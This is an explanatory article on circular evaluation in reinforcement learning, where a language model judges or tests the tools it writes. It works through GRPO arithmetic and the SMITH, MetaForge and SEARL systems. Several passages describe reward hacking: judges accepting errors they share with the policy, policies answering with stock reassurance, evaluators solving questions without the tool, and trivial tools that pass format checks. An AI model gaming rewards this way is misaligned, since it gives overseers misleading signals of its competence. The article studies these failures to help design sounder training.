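# Circular evaluation in reinforcement learning: when a language model judges the tools it writes

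## What circular evaluation is and where it enters training

In machine learning, evaluation is circular when the model being tested, or a copy of it, also gives the verdict or sets the standard. This has become a practical concern in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When a language model both writes the outputs and helps to score them, an error it makes in writing and misses in scoring earns reward, and the optimiser then makes that error more common.

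For example, suppose a language model receives a few solved questions about how many 1-bits a number has in binary, and must write a program that answers any such question. It writes a one-line Python function, `count_one_bits`, which converts the number to binary and counts the 1s, and a short description of how to call it. A judge, which is also a language model, reads both and gives 4 points out of 5 because the method is right for every non-negative number but the code doesn't handle negative ones. The optimiser compares that score with those of other attempts at the same prompt and adjusts the weights, making functions like this one more or less likely depending on how the others did. The function and its score come from *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which includes them in its judge's instructions as an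 example of good marking. The loop is circular, a case of self-judging, if the judge is the model that wrote the function or a copy of it, but not if the judge is an unrelated model.

The policy is the model being trained, and its outputs earn the reward. Here, it writes a tool, which is a piece of code, with a description of how to call it, that a model can use to answer questions. The schema is the description without the code, and it gives the tool's name, its parameters and their types. A judge reads an output and returns a score or a verdict. An evaluator is a model that calls the finished tool on test questions, and the share it answers correctly becomes reward. A verifier is a fixed program that checks an output by rule or by running it. For example, it can pass 76,778,227 to `count_one_bits` and compare the result with the correct count, 14.

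The judge in that example could see the expected answer, but a reference-free judge sees only the question and the output, so it has to rely on the knowledge in its own weights to decide whether the output is correct. Its true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors that Qwen 2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, made when judging its own solutions to simple integrals. The model rejected about 10% of the correct solutions and accepted about 10% of the wrong ones. The second figure may be a little high, because the program used to check the model's judgments sometimes failed correct solutions over formatting. These figures don't show what the rates would be for tools, which need a correct schema as well as a correct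 answer.

Even a 10% false-positive rate can mean that most accepted outputs are wrong when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose 5 outputs in 100 are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. On average, it accepts 4.5 correct outputs and 9.5 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

### How a score becomes a weight update

Group-relative methods turn scores into weight changes by comparison. The original one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method that it modifies, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO does without that network. The policy attempts the same prompt several times (64 times per question in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. For scores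 $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The optimiser applies this one number, the advantage, to every token (word or word fragment) of the attempt. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable in that context, a negative one makes them less probable, and a limit on the change keeps each step small. The formula has no term for correctness, so GRPO uses whatever marks the checker gives. Bay and Yearick (2026) make this point explicitly in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

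Here are four invented attempts at the bit-counting prompt. Attempt A is `count_one_bits`. Attempt B counts the 1s in only the lowest 16 bits and returns 9 for 76,778,227. Attempt C works, but its schema doesn't describe its one parameter. Attempt D counts the digit 1 in the decimal number and returns 0. A careful judge gives them 4, 2, 3 and 1, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. A less careful judge might give D a 5, perhaps because the code is tidy and the comments are long, and score the rest the same.

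| Attempt | Careful score | Advantage | Score with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 4 | +1.34 | 4 | +0.45 |
| B: lowest 16 bits only | 2 | −0.45 | 2 | −1.34 |
| C: correct, vague schema | 3 | +0.45 | 3 | −0.45 |
| D: counts decimal 1s | 1 | −1.34 | 5 | +1.34 |

The mean rises to 3.5. D's update changes sign, as expected, but so does C's. The optimiser now makes C less likely, even though C is a working tool and the judge gave it a 3 both times. A's update shrinks to a third of its former size.

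In general, adding $\delta$ points to one score in a group of $G$ lowers every other attempt by $\delta/G$ relative to the mean, so an attempt that was less than $\delta/G$ above the mean ends up below it. Here the shift is 4/4, or one point. In a group of 64, the same error would shift the others by only a sixteenth of a point, so large groups dilute an isolated error. But if a quarter of the policy's attempts resemble D and the judge consistently overrates them by 4 points, the mean rises by about one point at any group size.

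Many loops use accept-or-reject marks. When every attempt in a group gets the same mark, all advantages are zero and the group contributes no update. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. They calculate from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed marks. This makes sense with a verifier. The *DAPO* team used one because learned reward models tend to be vulnerable to reward hacking (outputs that score well without being good).

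If a fallible judge replaces the verifier, the filter can let through groups in which every attempt is wrong. *DAPO* uses groups of sixteen attempts. When all sixteen are wrong, a verifier rejects them all and the filter drops the group. A judge with a 10% false-positive rate, erring independently on each attempt, accepts at least one attempt in about 81% of such groups (1 − 0.9¹⁶). These groups then look mixed, so they pass the filter and enter training, where the only outputs rewarded are wrong.

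Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to a group's only accepted attempt. One accepted attempt among sixteen gets an advantage of 3.9, while each accepted attempt in an evenly split group gets 1.0. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised the division for weighting questions unevenly by difficulty, and its corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. By Bay and Yearick's formula for two-valued marks, the group with one accepted attempt gets 48% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO and 23% under Dr. GRPO. Leaving out the division therefore reduces the damage when a group's only accepted attempt was accepted wrongly, though the update still moves the model in the wrong direction.

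The useful signal that survives the judge's errors depends on the gap between its true-positive rate $t$ and its false-positive rate $f$. The judge accepts a share $tp + f(1-p)$ of all outputs, where $p$ is the share that are correct. Before any division by the standard deviation, a correct output therefore scores on average $(t-f)(1-p)$ above the mean, and a wrong one scores $(t-f)p$ below it. Training pushes in the right direction at 80% of the strength that a perfect verifier would give when $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 10%, and not at all when $t$ equals $f$.

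That result is fairly comforting, but it assumes that the judge's errors fall at random among the wrong outputs. A model that miscounts bits in one particular way may, as judge, accept that mistake every time. If it does, the false-positive rate for those outputs is close to 1 whatever the average, their advantage is positive, and training makes the mistake more frequent. Shared weights are a worry because they make it more plausible that the judge will accept the policy's errors. How often this happens is an empirical question.

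### Who does which job

Training a model to write tools involves four jobs: writing the tool, using it, judging it, and writing the tests or criteria it must meet. One model can do all four, or several parties can divide them. In SMITH, the training method of Tam and colleagues, the policy writes the tools and a copy of the policy uses them, but a program generates the test questions with exact answers, and the researchers wrote the scoring guide. This loop is only partly circular, as most real loops probably are. It is therefore more useful to ask which jobs depend on the policy's weights than to classify a whole system as circular or not.

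A model that judges a tool can miss different errors from a model that uses it. A judge that has the same misconception about binary numbers as the policy may approve a tool that returns wrong answers. An evaluator that uses the tool to answer questions with known answers will expose the error. But an evaluator that shares the policy's habits may call a badly described tool correctly, because it fills the gaps in the schema as the policy would, while an unrelated model might fail with the same tool.

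*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model simultaneously to write several responses to a prompt and to compare them in pairs. In one experiment, Simonds and colleagues extended the circle by having Qwen 2.5 7B also write the integration problems it practised on. The table compares these forms.

| Form of circularity | How the policy's weights enter | An error that can get through | Example |
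|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights as judge | The policy scores its own outputs | A mistake that the model makes and also accepts | Ou and colleagues |
| Synced copy as judge or evaluator | The training program overwrites the judge or evaluator with the policy's latest weights at intervals | A schema that only close relatives of the policy read correctly | Tam and colleagues, whose evaluator gets new weights every five steps |
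| Model-written tests | The policy or a copy writes the questions, the expected answers or both | A case missing from the tool and the tests alike, such as negative numbers | Simonds and colleagues (practice problems only) |
| Model-written criteria | The policy or a copy writes the scoring guide | A guide that rewards what the model already does | A policy that drafts the marking scheme for its own tools |

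A frozen copy of the policy falls between the first two rows. It starts with the policy's weights, and so with its blind spots, but does not change as the policy trains. Simonds and colleagues froze their judge to keep the reward stable, and when progress levelled off they suspected that the judge's fixed ability was the cause. Syncing the judge with the policy is meant to remove that limit. But it also changes the standard of measurement during the run, so a rising score can come from better tools, a more lenient judge, or an evaluator that has become better at using tools.

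### Why people accept the circularity

A verifier for `count_one_bits` is easy to write, and a judge's opinion adds little to the result of running the function. Many tasks have no such easy verifier. Summaries and stories have no single correct answer to check against, which is the reason Ou and colleagues give for letting the model judge. Simonds and colleagues mention the design of a small machine bolt, where a person can easily see whether the bolt meets its specification but a complete set of automatic checks would take a lot of work to write. Tools are a mixed case. A program can run the code and check the results if someone has test questions with known answers, but only a model or a person trying to use the tool can find out whether the schema is clear enough to call it from.

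Humans could judge the outputs instead, but that is slow and expensive. Training from human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), and changing the objective can mean collecting new ones. A model can grade thousands of new outputs as the policy produces them.

Another argument for self-judging, besides cost, is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Simonds and colleagues call this the generator-verifier gap. Their example is Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Finding the right expression requires a search, but checking it takes one line of calculation. Where the gap is wide, a model could in principle judge solutions that it can only sometimes produce. But this depends on the task. Seeing by inspection that `count_one_bits`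 is right, or that the decimal version is wrong, takes much the same knowledge of binary numbers as writing the function, so a gap in that knowledge affects both the writing and the judging.

Tam and colleagues, who call this problem circular evaluation, treat self-evaluation as inherently unreliable, for example because a judge may favour its own outputs. They add that a fixed external evaluator raises its own questions of trustworthiness. A competent judge of tools also has to be good at using them. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) cautions more generally that when one model is both the policy and the source of reward, it is hard to ensure that the reward is accurate.

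### From AI feedback to self-given reward

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. In a supervised stage, the model criticised its own answers against a written principle and revised them, and the researchers then trained a model on the revisions. In the reinforcement learning stage, a language model picked the less harmful of two answers. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a preference model on the mixture and used it to supply the reward. They called the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

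Constitutional AI was only partly circular. The model criticised itself in the supervised stage, but the judge in the second stage was a separate model, typically only pretrained, that applied sixteen principles written by people. Reward hacking still appeared. Policies trained for too long answered most hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues studied language models as graders of chat answers, and "LLM-as-a-judge" became the usual name for the practice. Tool making by language models began separately. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM, 2023), Tianle Cai and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write reusable tools from a few demonstrations, for a weaker model to call. According to Tam and colleagues, this work involved no training, so a tool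 that the weaker model could not use had no effect on how GPT-4 wrote the next one.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model as policy and judge. Over three rounds, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote answers, scored them using a judging prompt, and trained on the resulting preferences. They argued that human preferences may limit the reward to human level, and that a separate, frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the policy. They reported that the model became better at both following instructions and judging. The training method, direct preference optimization, learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer and does not compute a group mean, so an overrated answer harms training by becoming the preferred answer in a pair.

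Researchers have since continued to train models on rewards the models give themselves. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies this method to individual steps of a mathematical argument. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. Tam and colleagues tried self-judging on tools.

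## A complete reward for tools a model writes itself

Tam and colleagues' training method, SMITH (Schema-grounded Multi-task Iterative Tool Honing), combines test results with a language model's opinion in the reward for a tool. They name two main difficulties in training a model this way. One is circular evaluation. The other is that a tool can fail through its code or its schema, and the two faults need different corrections.

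### Writing tools and using them

Half of every training batch consists of build tasks, in which the policy reads four solved questions of one type, works out a general method, and writes a Python function with a schema. The training program then tests this tool on 16 other questions, whose answers the policy never sees. The questions come from Reasoning-Gym, a collection of puzzle generators with exact answers and adjustable difficulty. Tam and colleagues train on 13 of its task types, including bit counting, polynomial equations, Caesar ciphers and the Tower of Hanoi.

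The other half consists of use tasks. The policy receives a question and up to three schemas, one for a tool of the right type and two for unrelated tools, but no code. It has to pick the right tool from its description, fill in the parameters, and reach an answer within five turns. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns up to 2 points, with fewer points the more turns it takes (1.52 after two turns and 0.6 after five).

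The tools for the use tasks come from a pool that the policy fills as it trains. A tool enters the pool if it gets at least one of its 16 test questions right, regardless of the judge's assessment. The pool holds 20 tools per task type, and once it is full, each new tool replaces the lowest-scoring one. Early in training, the policy may therefore practise on tools that get most questions wrong.

Because the same weights learn both to write tools and to use them, the policy is trained to read the kind of schema it writes, and it receives less reward when it writes a schema it can't use.

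### Scoring one tool

Each tool from a build task gets three scores. The format score $r^{\text{fmt}}$ is 0.5 if the response contains exactly one block of Python and one schema, and the function name and parameters in the two agree. Otherwise it is 0. The evaluator accuracy $r^{\text{eval}}$ is the share of the 16 test questions that the evaluator answers correctly by calling the tool. The evaluator sees the schema and never the code. The training program adds these two scores to make what Tam and colleagues call the environment reward:

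$$r^{\text{env}} = r^{\text{fmt}} + r^{\text{eval}}, \qquad r^{\text{eval}} = \frac{\text{test questions answered correctly with the tool}}{16}$$

For the judge score, the judge reads the code and the schema and marks several qualities from 0 to 5. Its mark for overall quality, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes $s$. A fixed program then corrects for two faults that it can detect by rule:

$$r^{\text{judge}} = \begin{cases} -0.5 & \text{if the code has a syntax error} \\ 0.5\,s & \text{if the schema and the code disagree about the function's signature} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

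If the program can't extract both a function and a schema from the response, all the scores are zero.

Suppose a tool has a valid format, gets 12 of the 16 questions right, and receives 4 out of 5 from the judge, so $s$ is 0.8. Its format score is 0.5 and its evaluator accuracy is 12/16, or 0.75, which gives an environment reward of 1.25. Its judge reward is 0.8.

Tam and colleagues pass these two numbers to the optimiser separately, and the judge reward has its own coefficient. They don't report the coefficient for the final system. An earlier configuration used a coefficient of 0.5 and added the two rewards, which would give this tool a total reward of 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.65.

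The judge has more influence than its 0.4 share of that 1.65 suggests. The format score is the same for every valid tool, so among valid tools it cancels out when the optimiser subtracts the group's average. The rest of the reward is 0.0625 for each correct test answer and, at a coefficient of 0.5, 0.1 for each point from the judge. One point from the judge is therefore worth 1.6 correct answers, and a judge that overrates a tool by two points offsets more than three wrong answers.

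The balance could be different if the optimiser computes a separate advantage for each reward, which the description of separate "axes" may mean. Suppose the judge gives seven of a group's eight tools a 4 and the last one a 5. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the last tool an advantage of 2.6 on the judge's axis, however small the difference between a 4 and a 5 was meant to be. Someone who builds a similar loop should therefore decide whether to combine the rewards before or after normalising them, and then choose a coefficient.

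Tam and colleagues also instruct the judge not to simulate running the code or check numerical results, because they consider that unreliable. The judge looks instead for structural faults, such as unfinished branches, hard-coded limits, or a method that doesn't suit the task. One example in the instructions gives a neatly written quadratic solver 4 for clarity but 1 overall, because the sample question has degree five. The overall mark also can't exceed the mark for code correctness by more than one point. These are sensible precautions against rewarding code for being tidy, but they leave the evaluator to do almost all the checking of whether the tool returns correct answers.

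### What keeps the loop honest

The known answers are the strongest defence because they expose errors that the policy and the judge share. When the evaluator's answer and the known answer are different strings, another language model decides whether they are equivalent, for example when one is a fraction and the other a decimal. This is a much narrower task than judging a tool, but a lenient equivalence check would accept some wrong answers.

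An evaluator could also hide a bad tool by solving the question itself. To stop it from skipping the tool, Tam and colleagues count an answer only if the evaluator reached it through a successful tool call. They don't describe a check for an evaluator that calls a useless tool, ignores the result and reasons its way to the answer. This loophole may matter for some task types, since the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scores 58.0% on the training task types without any tools.

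Easy examples and hard tests guard against tools that fit only what the policy has seen. For bit counting, the four examples use numbers up to one million, and the test questions use numbers between 10 million and 100 million. A function that counts the 1s in only the lowest 20 bits is right for every example, because one million is less than 2²⁰. It is wrong for every test number, because the leading 1 of each lies above the twentieth bit. Its evaluator accuracy is zero, so it never enters the pool. Tests for other task types are also harder than the examples. Polynomials go from degree one or two to degree three to five, and the Tower of Hanoi goes from three disks to five. The method needs a generator that can produce harder questions with answers known to be correct, and many real tasks have no such generator.

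The evaluator starts as a copy of the untrained policy and is synced with the policy every five steps, or about a dozen times in a 60-step run. Tam and colleagues want it to improve with the policy without shifting at every update. In an early run, the tool scores collapsed just after a sync, though the team traced most of the drop to another cause.

Because the evaluator is so close to the policy, training could produce schemas that only related models can use. Tam and colleagues gave tools from the trained 4B policy to two other models. LFM2.5-350M, a small model from a different developer, scored 11.6% on unseen task types without tools, 23.4% with tools from the untrained 4B model, and 42.9% with tools from the trained one. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model from the policy's family, scored 74.5% with the policy's tools and 71.9% with its own. These results are reassuring, because the small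 model from another family should have struggled with schemas that only related models can use.

They also trained a version in which LFM2.5-350M supplied the reward for tool writing. With LFM2.5-350M as the user, the resulting tools did slightly better on the training task types but clearly worse on unseen ones, at 30.2% against 42.9%. So an unrelated evaluator isn't necessarily better, at least when it is much weaker than the policy.

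Keeping the judge's reward on a separate axis is the mildest of the defences. It lets an engineer see when the judge's scores differ from the evaluator's, and reduce the judge's weight without changing the rest of the reward. But both rewards train the same policy, so a mistaken score from the judge still pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

### Results with parts removed

The main run trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with eight attempts per prompt. The trained model scored 79.9% on ten task types left out of training. When Tam and colleagues prompted models to make tools as LATM does, the same model without this training scored 58.3%, and the 30B model scored 74.1%. The strongest competitor on these tasks, CRAFT, scored 76.5%. It is a more elaborate system that prompts a model to build a library of tools.

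The reported spread for SMITH, 2.2 points, comes from evaluating the trained model repeatedly, so it does not include variation between training runs. The gain over the untrained model is far too large to be evaluation noise, but the 3.4-point lead over CRAFT is less certain.

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Tam and colleagues removed one part at a time and trained without it. TabMWP-Hard consists of questions about tables, which Tam and colleagues padded with hundreds or thousands of irrelevant rows. GQA consists of questions about photographs. The policy doesn't see the photographs, and its tool has to answer by combining three ready-made vision functions.

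| Version of the 4B system | Seen task types | Unseen task types | TabMWP-Hard | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.9 | 47.0 | 19.7 | 20.9 |
| No judge | 82.6 | 67.8 | 18.3 | 42.6 |
| No sync | 80.3 | 66.9 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| One test question instead of 16 | 78.6 | 73.9 | 46.8 | 32.3 |
| Full system | 86.6 | 78.3 | 40.4 | 42.6 |

Removing the judge lowers accuracy on unseen task types by 10.5 points but doesn't change it on GQA. Removing the sync, which leaves a separate, fixed 4B model as evaluator, lowers accuracy by 11.4 points on unseen task types and 18.0 on GQA. Taken at face value, these results show that both parts of the reward that depend on a model help, and that an evaluator updated along with the policy works better than a fixed one.

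Tam and colleagues conclude that each component contributes incrementally, but the scores don't rise step by step. A version trained only on writing tools, again with a 4B evaluator, scored 68.8% on unseen task types, slightly better than the version with the use task but no sync. The three reduced versions scored within two points of one another, and the full system scored about ten points above them all. The parts may only work together, or the full system may have had a good run, and one result per version isn't enough to tell which.

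In the version with one test question, $r^{\text{eval}}$ is either 0 or 1, which makes it much noisier than a share of 16 questions. Accuracy falls on three of the four measures, as one would expect, but it rises by 6.4 points on the tables, which is also puzzling. Nothing in the design explains the rise, but the evaluation method may. The trained model writes one tool for a whole benchmark and applies it to every question, so a tool that happens to be good or bad can change the score a lot.

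### Which model is the judge?

What the "no judge" result means depends on which model was the judge, and Tam and colleagues contradict themselves about this. They write in the introduction that they periodically synchronise the judge with the policy. In Appendix B they analyse an earlier configuration with a fixed external Qwen3-30B judge and say that the final design uses a "self-synced policy checkpoint" instead.

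Their account of the experiments, however, suggests that the judge was an external model. They contrast a variant in which the policy judges itself with "an external 30B-A3B model", and in the limitations they describe that variant as dropping the external judge. The method section doesn't settle this, because there they call the judge separate and mention syncing only for the evaluator. In the later appendices, they give the five-step interval for the evaluator and print the judge's instructions, but don't name the model that received them.

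The judge in the 8B experiments was more likely an external model, because a self-judging variant would hardly differ from the standard system if the standard judge were already a copy of the policy. It is less clear which judge the 4B experiments used. If it was the 30B model, the 10.5 points may come partly from the larger model's knowledge, and they would be evidence for outside help. If it was a synced copy of the policy, they would be evidence that a model's opinion of its own tools can improve those tools. Tam and colleagues claim in their conclusion that SMITH does without "a larger frozen teacher", which fits only the synced copy.

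A smaller contradiction also affects the judge's score. According to the appendix on prompts, every function must be named `solve` and take a single parameter named `question`. Under the judge's marking guide, `solve` is a poor, generic name, and putting all the input into one string earns low marks. If both rules applied, the judge marked down every tool that passed the format check. The penalty would be roughly the same for all tools, so much of it would cancel within a group, but the judge would have less of its scale left for telling good tools from bad.

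### When the policy judges its own tools

The Self-Judge variant is the most direct test of self-judging for tools in this work. Tam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B twice, once with the standard judge scoring its tools and once with Qwen3-8B scoring them itself, using the same instructions.

| Qwen3-8B | Seen task types | Unseen task types | TabMWP-Hard | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.6 | 72.2 | 42.4 | 17.3 |
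| Standard judge | 79.4 | 81.7 | 56.7 | 28.7 |
| Self-Judge | 74.7 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 16.3 |

With self-judging, accuracy on unseen task types rose from 81.7% to 85.9%, the highest of any 8B version. It fell from 79.4% to 74.7% on the task types used in training, and from 28.7% to 16.3% on visual questions (GQA). The GQA score is a point below the untrained model's, so the self-judged run kept none of the standard run's gain on that benchmark.

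Tam and colleagues suggest that the smaller judge gives a weaker but less biased signal on the training tasks. This could be right, but they don't report either judge's accuracy or bias, so the explanation is a guess. It also doesn't explain the GQA result, where a less biased judge should have helped, or at least done no harm.

The result can't show that self-judging is safe, because the variant replaces only one of the rewards. The evaluator still tests each tool against exact answers. In the worked example above, those tests and the format check supply 1.25 points whoever the judge is, and a tool that returns wrong results loses most of those points however highly the policy rates it. The result is therefore little evidence of what would happen if the policy's own rating had to replace this reliable measure of correctness.

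If the standard judge was the external 30B model, the comparison also changes two things at once, because the new judge is both the policy itself and much smaller. The lower score on seen task types could come from self-judging or from using a less capable judge. A run with an unrelated 8B model as the judge would separate the two effects.

The improvement could also be due to chance. Tam and colleagues don't report the spread over training seeds for either run, and the scores are based on few tools. The average over ten task types rose by 4.2 points, or 42 points in total, so a single tool could account for the entire rise by going from 50% to 92%.

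On GQA, the model writes ten candidate tools, keeps the one that does best on 100 validation questions, and uses it for all 2,516 test questions. The fall from 28.7% to 16.3% is far larger than the sampling error on that many questions, but it may reflect the difference between the two programs selected. Scores for another 4B model in the same work, which had learned tool writing from GPT-4.1's examples, varied by 12 points on games and 15 on logic when Tam and colleagues evaluated it repeatedly. Repeating both 8B runs with several seeds, and sampling several tools per task, would show whether the pattern is real.

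### Paying for right answers

Two other systems do not score a tool's quality directly. They reward the policy when it completes a task correctly, and treat writing tools as an intermediate step.

In *MetaForge*, Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, to decide whether to answer a question directly, call an existing tool or request a new one. A correct answer earns 1 point. Among the correct attempts at a question, those that spend less time on tools earn up to 1 more. A correct attempt also earns 0.5 if it created a valid tool and another 0.5 if it reused one from the library. Format adds or subtracts 0.2. A wrong answer earns no bonus for speed or tools.

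The speed bonus discourages unnecessary tool making. If two attempts at a question both succeed, one that answers quickly without a new tool earns 2.2, while one that creates a tool and takes the longest earns 1.7. Creating a tool therefore increases the reward mainly when attempts without it fail.

The reward depends on a model's judgment when the system checks whether a new tool is valid. The tool's scripts must run without errors, and a judge model must confirm that the tool matches the policy's request. If the judge wrongly approves a tool, an attempt that already had the right answer gains half a point, which is much less harmful than rewarding a wrong answer. But the tool also goes into the shared library, where later attempts may call it. When several new tools overlap, a judge model also selects which one to keep.

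This arrangement is hardly circular. The policy only describes the tool it needs, and a separate 235-billion-parameter model writes the code. Wei and colleagues list GPT-5 as the judge in their training settings. The policy can learn when to request a tool and how to phrase the request, but training never changes the model that writes the code.

Average accuracy over 12 benchmarks rose from 73.8% to 88.1%, but only to 81.9% without the reward for creating and reusing tools. Removing that reward lowered accuracy most on WebSight, a website-generation benchmark for which the available tools had no suitable function, from 98.3% to 73.5%. The system accepted 123 of the trained policy's 190 attempts to create a tool, compared with 5 of 34 for the untrained model. That acceptance rate depends partly on the judge's own verdicts, so the benchmark accuracy is better evidence that the tools work.

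In *SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes its own tools, and no judge scores them. A Qwen3-4B model breaks a problem into steps, writes small reusable functions for some of them, and runs each function as soon as it is written. A correct final answer earns 1 point. Fixed rules give further rewards for plans that the program can parse, tools that meet the registration format, calls that run and return valid output, and responses with the right structure. Only the tools from the highest-scoring attempt at each problem enter the permanent collection. A text-embedding model, which measures how similar two descriptions are, is used to merge near-duplicates and to help find tools for later problems. Qwen3-32B grades the final benchmark answers by comparing them with known answers, but it does not evaluate the tools.

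| System | Who writes the tool | What makes a tool pay | What a model's opinion decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMITH (Tam and colleagues) | The policy | Correct answers to 16 held-out questions, valid format, judge score | A separate part of the reward, and whether differently written answers match |
| MetaForge (Wei and colleagues) | A separate 235B model | A correct answer in the same attempt, if the tool is valid | Whether the tool fits the request, and which duplicate to keep |
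| SEARL (Feng and colleagues) | The policy | A correct final answer, plus rewards for valid format and error-free runs | Nothing about a tool's quality |

Removing the judge leaves one less way for a model's blind spots to affect the reward, but the remaining rules are easy to satisfy. A function that returns its input unchanged can meet SEARL's registration format and run without errors. The reward for the final answer doesn't reliably filter out such a function either, because the policy may solve the problem by other means and the whole attempt still gets credit. Feng and colleagues penalize redundant calls and failed attempts to create tools, but they acknowledge that the reward may encourage superficial reward hacking and that many of the tools are too trivial for other models to reuse.

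SEARL matched or beat four other reinforcement learning methods on four sets of questions that require several facts, but it fell behind ordinary GRPO on two of three mathematics benchmarks, scoring 68.2% on MATH500 against GRPO's 73.6%.

SMITH's evaluator is stricter because it tests each tool on 16 new and harder questions before giving the tool credit for accuracy. MetaForge and SEARL can reward the creation of a tool after it has helped with a single problem, or was merely present when the policy solved one. Their practical advantage is that they need only one known answer per problem, whereas SMITH needs a supply of related questions for every kind of tool.

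## Testing whether a model can tell its good work from its bad

Known answers are useful both before and during training. If a policy will judge its own tools, the first check is to have it write a few hundred, run them to find out which are correct, and ask it for a verdict on each without showing it the results. Comparing the verdicts with the results gives the judge's true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$ on the kind of tool the policy writes at the start of training.

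### What a pass rate can hide

If a share $p$ of the policy's tools are correct, the share that the judge accepts is

$$\text{pass rate} = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

If 20% of the policy's tools are correct, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.6, then out of 100 tools the judge passes 18 of the 20 correct ones and 48 of the 80 wrong ones. The pass rate is 66%, but only 27% of the tools that pass are correct. Someone who saw only the verdicts would think that the policy gets about two thirds of its tools right, when it gets one fifth right.

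A perfect judge would also pass 66% of the tools if the policy were right 66% of the time, so we need labels as well as the pass rate to distinguish the two cases. Overall accuracy can also mislead. This judge gives the right verdict on 18 correct tools and 32 wrong ones, so it is 50% accurate. A judge that rejected every tool would be 80% accurate but useless as a source of reward.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a measure that avoids this problem. They take the share of accepted outputs that are correct (27% here), subtract the share of all outputs that are correct (20%), and call the difference verifier gain. It estimates how much accuracy a system would gain by trying again until the judge accepts an answer. In the symbols above,

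$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(t-f)}{\text{pass rate}}$$

which is about 7 points for the example judge. The gain is positive whenever $t$ exceeds $f$. It is small when the policy is nearly always right, because there is little left to improve, and also when the policy is nearly always wrong, unless $f$ is very low.

### Discrimination and AUC

All these figures depend on the cut-off, the lowest score at which the judge accepts an output. Discrimination is the judge's ability to score correct outputs above wrong ones, regardless of the cut-off. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots $t$ against $f$ for every cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge that scores at random has 0.5.

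Suppose a judge scores three correct tools 5, 4 and 3, and three wrong tools 4, 2 and 1. There are nine ways to pair a correct tool with a wrong one. The correct tool scores higher in seven pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. A yes-or-no judge has only one cut-off, so its AUC is $(1+t-f)/2$, which is 0.65 for the example judge.

In group-relative training, a judge's discrimination matters more than its leniency, because a point added to every score cancels out within the group. But the AUC must be computed from attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes equal numbers of bit-counting tools, 80% of them correct, and polynomial tools, 20% of them correct. A judge that gives every bit-counting tool a 4 and every polynomial tool a 2 has an AUC of 0.80 over the whole set. Within each task, all its scores are the same, so its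 AUC is 0.5 and GRPO gets no update from them.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then said in a single word whether each was correct, without running it or reasoning about it. The researchers tried to predict correctness from the probability of that answer, the model's internal activations and the agreement among its attempts. These predictors carried over from one benchmark to another largely because they identified problems on which the model tended to fail. They were much worse at ranking programs written for the same problem. A judge with a good AUC pooled across problems may therefore contribute very little to GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem.

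A confidence filter would keep only the verdicts the model is sure of. Campos and colleagues also tested this idea, by predicting whether each verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder, a classifier trained on the activations that control the yes-or-no answer had an AUC 0.09 higher than the answer's own probability when the programming language changed. This advantage didn't hold consistently for gpt-oss or on a new benchmark, so a confidence filter needs its own test on the tasks where it will be used.

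### Missing errors without favouritism

A model that judges its own work may overrate it out of self-preference, but it can also miss errors without favoring itself. Suppose a policy has learned the false rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year, and it writes a calendar tool using that rule. When it judges the tool, it applies the same rule and approves the tool. It would approve the same mistake from any other author, because it lacks the knowledge needed to recognize the error.

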